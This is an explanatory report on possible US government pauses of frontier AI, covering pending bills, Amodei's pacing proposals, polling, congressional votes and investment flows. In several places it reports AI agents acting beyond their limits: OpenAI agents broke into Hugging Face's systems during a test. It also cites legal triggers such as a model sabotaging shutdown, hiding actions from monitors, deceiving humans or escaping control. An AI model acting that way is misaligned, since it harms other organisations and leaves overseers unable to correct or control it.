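# Would governments pause frontier AI development, and what would the prospect do to investment?

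## What is a government pause on frontier AI, and why do investors care?

A government pause on frontier AI is a law, order or international agreement that stops companies from developing AI systems more capable than today's, or caps how capable new systems may be, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

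By early December 2026 no government had adopted a pause, but politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies were publicly debating one. This raises two questions. Will the United States adopt a pause, alone or with other countries? And how does expecting one affect share prices, financing and data centre construction, even if it never comes?

### Making and selling a frontier model

A frontier model begins with pre-training, in which computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it has its basic abilities. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Inference is running the finished model for customers, for example to answer a question or write software. A company trains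 each model more or less once, then runs it for as long as people pay to use it.

Training and inference are easy to confuse because they use similar chips in similar buildings. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power, or compute, was split roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. Most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of new models. A rule that covers only very large training runs would therefore let companies do much of the research behind the next model, but not build it.

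AI developers earn their income from inference, which means running existing models for customers. Training earns nothing until the new model has customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, with about 80% coming from customers who pay according to how much they use its model, Claude. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic took in $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training, so revenue more than covered inference and the loss came from training.

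Most proposals for a pause would stop training but not inference, so companies could keep selling the models they already offer. The best-known early proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not do so quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It added that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. A more recent proposal, Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, applies the same distinction to hardware. It would halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips that can only run approved ones.

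A pause mainly deprives a company of its next model, which is a serious loss. Anthropic acknowledges in its share-sale prospectus that releasing ever more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue.

### Pauses, bans and slowdowns

People who argue about "a pause" often have different things in mind. David Manheim, who took part in an online debate about a pause in 2023, concluded that many opponents had been attacking something its supporters did not want. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about that debate, sorts the positions by when a pause would begin and what would end it. The organisers found nobody to argue for the open letter's plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Some people wanted to delay a pause until dangerous AI was close. Others wanted to stop until there was a regulator to license new models,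 and a few wanted a total stop lasting decades.

A conditional pause begins only when a stated danger sign appears, such as a model that can copy itself onto other computers. Its supporters reason that safety researchers learn most from advanced models, so a month of research just before AI becomes dangerous is worth more than a month now. The weakness is that people might not recognise that period when it arrives. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a milder version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and if a system crossed one, companies would get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work.

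A ban has no planned end date and usually aims at superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. A ban on superintelligence alone would not necessarily restrict companies sooner than a pause, because they could keep training better models until they came close to the legal limit.

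Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The term spread in 2026, largely through Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies halt model training. Press reports blur the difference between pacing and pausing. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, UA.News called the delay a "pause" in its headline, although it was one company's own decision and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

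A data-centre moratorium, by contrast, halts the approval or construction of new data centres, whatever their owners would use them for. Companies could keep training frontier models in their existing centres, while a hospital or bank that wanted more capacity for inference might find none to rent. Much of the support for a moratorium comes from complaints about electricity bills and noise, so it can appeal to people with no view on superintelligence.

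### One name for all AI

These reports have been harder to read since 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* points out that the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, so it would include an email spam filter.

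So the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies and has nothing to do with prohibiting superintelligence. But when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont calls for a ban on superintelligence, he is using the word in its older, narrower sense. Spelling is a fair guide to which sense is meant, since the administration writes "Super Intelligence" and the industry usually writes "superintelligence". California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same. Below, "superintelligence" always has the narrow sense.

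### Why distant profits set today's share price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can be invested in the meantime and later money may never arrive. If investors discount future money at 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today. The present value of a company's profits is the sum of the profits expected in every future year, each discounted in this way. A share price follows investors' best guess at that sum, so it moves when their guess changes, even if the company's current business has not.

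Profits expected in the next few years account for a good part of an established food manufacturer's value, but very little of a frontier AI company's. Anthropic ran an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, though it took in more cash than it spent. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), some investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in late October. That is about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, and it makes sense only if revenue keeps multiplying for years. The company expects that growth to come from better models, which a pause would hold back. The valuation had been around $2 trillion a week earlier, and it fell because investors saw new financial details and revised their guesses.

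### Where the money goes

Investors' money goes first to the AI companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held more than $131 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, often years ahead. The Indian Express lists Anthropic's minimum commitments as $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together these are about twice Anthropic's cash and short-term investments and nearly eight times its revenue of the previous twelve months. Anthropic owes most of this whether or not it uses the capacity.

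The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, then build the capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, which is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). With Oracle included, the hyperscalers spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in (PYMNTS Intelligence, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). Only Microsoft covered its share from operating cash. The other four drew on reserves or raised money, so investors also fund the construction by buying the hyperscalers' own shares and bonds. In October Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by selling new shares.

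From there the money goes to chipmakers and builders. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough for roughly 800,000 American homes, costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60% of the cost of owning and running such a centre. That money goes to chip designers such as Nvidia and, through them, to memory makers. Memory is now nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip. Much of the rest of the centre's cost is for construction, cooling and electrical equipment.

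Google and Amazon both sell compute to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google also competes with it. Bad news for a frontier lab can therefore hurt a hyperscaler in two ways, because the lab may order less compute and the hyperscaler's stake in it may lose value. But Epoch AI has estimated that frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, so even a complete halt to frontier training would remove only part of the demand for chips.

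### From the open letter to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the open letter calling for a six-month pause. It has since collected more than 31,000 signatures.
- Autumn 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban.
- December 2025: Sanders calls for a data-centre moratorium, the lead item in that week's news in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025).
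- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies sign a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They ask for the means to slow down but not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. OpenAI models have by then broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.
- Early September 2026: Sanders pushes for a law that would force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.
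- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his first pacing essay. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorse it within nine hours, by the timeline of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Trump and the Chinese government both reject a slowdown, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. AI shares fall that month and again in November.
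- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order, and AI companies sign the White House Accord.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections, with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, by the count of Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading. The company raises $81.3 billion, the most in any first sale of shares to the public.
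- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces its six-week delay. Hours later OpenAI proposes flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.
- The week to 6 December 2026: Sanders declares AI a "national emergency" and asks Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

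## What pauses have been proposed, and what would each one stop?

Four bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would let the federal government stop some part of the AI business. One would pause frontier development outright, two would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop in an emergency, and one would halt data-centre construction. Outside Congress, several states are considering data-centre moratoria, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that the companies slow down together with the government's help. Any of the four bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

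### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

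"Matches or exceeds" is a lower threshold than usual. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* described the bill as covering only AI that exceeds people at most tasks. Under the summary's wording, a system that merely equalled people across many tasks would be illegal, and a regulator could argue that some models already on sale meet that threshold.

The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors apparently mean to leave existing products alone, since Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". But today's models can already deceive people to some degree, so the ban might cover them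 too.

The pause on advanced AI has no end date. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules and procedures for reviewing models. Its length would depend on how quickly a president and Congress could set up the department. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause early by writing weak rules, and failing to staff the department would prolong it.

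After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and win approval before releasing it. Regulators would have full access to their systems, staff and buildings. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Sanders said he took the penalties from laws against developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also direct the United States to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

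### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Most of it concerns audits. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

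The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage (not counting a fall in share prices), in one incident. The model would have to cause the harm in one of the listed ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying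 out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but only for a short time. A provisional order, which would need only a preliminary finding, would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding to renew it. Without a renewal, the two orders in succession could stop work for at most 135 days. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

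An order would apply to only one developer's model, so stopping the whole industry would take a separate finding against each company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that companies would have to report many more events than the secretary would have the power to act on. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it even if nobody was harmed, but the secretary could step in only if the danger reached the catastrophic threshold.

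### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in the same month, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop inference and shut a model down. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

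The homeland security secretary could order a company to use its switch after a "covered incident". An incident would be covered if a model caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage by acting in a way nobody intended. It would also be covered if a model sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. These thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's, but the secretary could act only after an incident had happened.

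It must also have happened outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the law would not have applied. The government could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's computers.

The listed actions all concern running a model, not training one. The bill covers products that companies sell to others, so it would probably also miss a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use. An order would have no expiry date. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then appeal to a federal court.

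A company that ignored an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so a large developer might lose more by switching off its main model than by paying the fine. The bill also allows the government to seek a court injunction, and that threat matters more than the fine.

Other lawmakers have proposed AI safety measures that would not stop any development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, and a Senate draft that would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

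### Data-centre moratoria

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that its sponsors presented it as a way to allow time for federal rules on AI. The bill quotes warnings about human extinction and the 2023 open letter alongside complaints about jobs and electricity.

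From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one. The bill does not define "upgrade", so an owner who replaced old chips with faster ones might be breaking the law. The moratorium would end only when Congress expressly lifted it and passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment, and let nearby communities refuse new sites.

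The energy secretary could enforce the moratorium by issuing subpoenas, carrying out inspections and withholding future permits. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. It would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. A chipmaker such as Nvidia could therefore lose foreign customers and demand from new American data centres at the same time.

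The bill covers inference because of how it defines a data centre. A site qualifies if its owner uses it for "the development or operation" of AI models at scale, and operation means inference. A site also qualifies, whatever it runs, if it draws more than 20 megawatts (a fiftieth of the power of a one-gigawatt centre) and has either liquid cooling or server racks that use a great deal of power. A bank's own computing centre could therefore qualify without running any AI.

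A law that did try to separate training from serving customers would be hard to enforce from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a centre training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The owner can also switch the same chips from one job to the other. A moratorium therefore restricts frontier development only indirectly, by limiting how much computing power companies will have later, and companies decide how to use it. If OpenAI ran short, it could ration customers to protect its next model, which is the opposite of what supporters of a pause want, though lost revenue would limit how far it could go.

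States can act without Congress. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic governor-elect of Texas, campaigned on an immediate moratorium on new data-centre approvals, to last until the state had protections for electricity, water and other concerns. Her pledge is narrower than the Senate bill because it doesn't cover sites that already have permits. Texas still matters nationally: *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Wells Fargo estimate that the state has 27% of planned American data-centre capacity. A pause proposed in Virginia would last a fixed three years.

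Voters in ten states also decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. According to Mollman, they supported some form of restriction or ban in 40 of them. Local limits can delay projects and raise their cost, but they can also push a project to another county or state. These 40 therefore restrict AI much less than one national moratorium would.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

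Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. Amodei writes that it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling advanced AI from the weak models of the time. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

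He proposes starting with embedded evaluators. Each company would give outside experts roughly the access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents while models were still in training. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the commitment credible because it means giving up some confidentiality and letting outsiders publish bad news. The evaluators had begun work by December, but thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were giving them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

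Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks heed their supervisors because the government can punish banks, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. The comparison would hold better under the FRONTIER Act, whose licensed verifiers could refer a dangerous model to the commerce secretary.

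Development would slow down in the next part of the plan, which he calls democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that becomes able to break into computer systems on its own. Its developer would have to pass certain safety tests before going further. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

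Such an agreement might be illegal, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that a safety motive would probably not make an agreement merely to slow down legal. The companies would face less legal risk if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable. Amodei recognises the problem and asks for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. He would prefer regulation of every American frontier company, because it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. Critics see a commercial motive, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the rules would burden newcomers far more than Anthropic.

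The last is global coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four levels of agreement. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. Until such an agreement exists, he would limit any slowdown by American companies to the length of their lead over China.

In his November follow-up, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own requirements on frontier audits and incident reports. He rejects a pause in the follow-up, although in September he had listed a full pause as a possible agreement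 with China. Thezvi asked him to say plainly whether he would want one if every country took part.

### How far the other executives agreed

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed the September essay, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Holding back releases is nearly the reverse of pausing training, because companies would keep spending on new models while giving up, for a time, the income from selling them.

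Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. OpenAI did pause some of its training and the work on its next flagship model after the Hugging Face incident. Hassabis approved of the essay's direction but said the details needed work. Earlier in 2026 he had said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too.

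None of them agreed to a particular speed, and no formula for setting one existed. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their appeal would otherwise look like an attempt to capture their regulators. Two months later, Leicht (2026) still found in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He warned that policymakers might hastily adopt a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one first.

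### Which spending each proposal would cut

The table shows what each proposal would restrict directly. A pause on training would probably also reduce data centre construction, because companies build data centres partly for future models. However, none of the proposals to restrict training would require companies to stop building them.

| Proposal | Training | Inference | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
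| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stops for advanced AI until rules exist, and permanently for superintelligence | Existing products continue, by the sponsors' account; new models need approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Can stop for one company's model, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Can stop for the same model and period | No direct limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Not among the listed actions | Can stop for the model involved, with no set end | No direct limit |
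| Data Center Moratorium Act | Continues on existing capacity | Continues on existing capacity | Stops, including work under way |
| Hinojosa's pledge in Texas | Continues on existing capacity | Continues on existing capacity | New approvals stop in Texas |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | No direct limit | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Amodei's coordinated pacing | Slows, possibly under a cap on compute | Existing products continue; new models may arrive later | No direct limit |

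## Is there enough political support in the United States?

A federal pause does not have enough political support at present. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but in one poll voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by three to one. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they have not agreed on a pause. They also lack the seats to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes a slowdown.

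### What voters tell pollsters

In a September 2026 survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, 68% supported a 🠶temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25% opposed the combination, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour. Voters judged the two measures together, so the survey doesn't show how many supported either one alone. They also answered before the sponsors had published the bill's text, so opponents had had little chance to attack its details. Greg Casar, the bill's co-author, was rounding the survey's figures when he said in an interview, KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, that about 70% of Americans support an immediate ban on superintelligence and about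 25% oppose one.

Other pollsters made people choose between a pause and something else. In mid-September, Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. They could answer that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should go on because of the benefits they could bring. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, describes the wording, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the American results. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between the policies in several pairs and published the answers in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

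| Pollster | The choice | Pause or ban | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI together with a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Public First | A pause, or continued development | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

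The second and fourth rows come from the same voters in the same survey. Many apparently chose the ban over no regulation because it was the only regulation offered. Members of Congress can vote for standards instead, so the fourth row is closest to the choice they face.

A supporter of a pause could fairly object that this question assumed standards would work, because it described them as measures against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. If voters came to believe that no standard could prevent that, some might go back to preferring a ban.

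The effect of a poll's sponsor is harder to isolate than the effect of its wording. Both groups above found majority support for the policy they favour. News organisations, which have less at stake, have found majorities for slowing development but not for stopping it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of adults in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it.

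Americans already wanted caution on AI before the events of 2026. *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), by Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI rules, cites a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans wanted the government to put AI safety first even if that slowed development. People can hold that view without being hostile to AI. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 57% said AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

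Republicans are more divided than Democrats. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, Public First found that 44% supported a pause and 40% supported carrying on. Nearly half of Trump's voters also said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks. Results by age are less reliable. The AI Policy Institute found older voters much more worried than younger ones, while the Associated Press and NORC found the reverse.

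### How much voters care

Majorities like these have existed for years without producing a law. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 YouGov poll for the same AI Policy Institute in which 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Members of Congress could ignore that result as long as few people voted on the issue.

That may have changed in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the coming session, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of superintelligence. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) identifies the cost of living and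 perceived corruption as the campaign's main themes.

Newsweek's analysis, as Mollman reported, found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. This is weak evidence that their support caused their losses, because Republicans were friendlier to data centres on average and lost seats across the country for many reasons.

Fear of extinction is also less common than other worries about AI. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of secure systems being hacked, 65% of many jobs being lost and 33% of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politicians can respond to the more common fears by proposing security rules or help for workers, without stopping frontier development.

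### The votes a law would need

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will have 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). They will control the Senate 56 to 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026).

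A Democratic majority in the House can pass a bill without any Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Democrats could change that rule with a simple majority, but they would still face the president's veto.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If all Democrats voted for a pause, they would still need 11 Republican senators and 30 House Republicans (28 if Democrats won both runoffs). The Senate is harder because a quarter of its Republicans would have to defy their own president, compared with about a sixth in the House.

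Even a united Democratic vote is unlikely for now. Some Democrats publicly dismissed Sanders's data-centre moratorium as "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026). In August, the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding his call for a pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that this was a strategic error because a Republican such as Vice President JD Vance might back a data-centre moratorium first.

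### Who backs a pause and who backs audits

Along with Sanders and Casar, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, supports the bill to pause advanced AI. He also plans his own bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. In Michigan, Democratic Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Democratic Representative-elect William Lawrence called for a pause during his campaign. Crowell & Moring's account of frontier safety proposals lists no Republican backing a pause or a ban.

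Some Republicans have sponsored milder measures. Jay Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Nathaniel Moran co-wrote the kill-switch bill. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri has joined a Democrat on a bill that would let victims of AI hacking sue the companies responsible. Several influential Democrats also prefer oversight to a pause, including Mark Warner of Virginia, who wants a federal standards agency to lead testing of AI models, and Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws.

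Congress failed to act in September, when public alarm was highest. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance of a law before the election was almost gone. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

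Since the election, members of Congress have made more progress organising themselves than agreeing on a bill. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes trouble for the FRONTIER Act. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is adding audits of recursive self-improvement and letting states keep stricter laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Without him, the bill could lose some of the Republican votes it needs.

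The parties have found it easier to agree on chips. Johnson and Jeffries both want to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over contacts between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent. Those restrictions would hold back Chinese developers and leave American ones free to continue.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The leading ideas were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules, and some members also wanted a kill switch. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. She hopes for a deal that would regulate frontier development without pausing it.

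### Trump's position and the White House Accord

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". WLRN reported that he also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The midterms did not change his mind, and three days after the vote he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his name for AI.

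Trump sees AI as vital to competing with other countries and to driving the stock market, according to the Associated Press. If news of a possible pause pushes share prices down, he has one more reason to oppose the pause. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, but added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point.

His record on data centres suggests what sort of deal he might prefer. In August he warned that places refusing them could become "backwards and poor". By October he was responding to growing local opposition by suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend", but he still wanted the data centres built.

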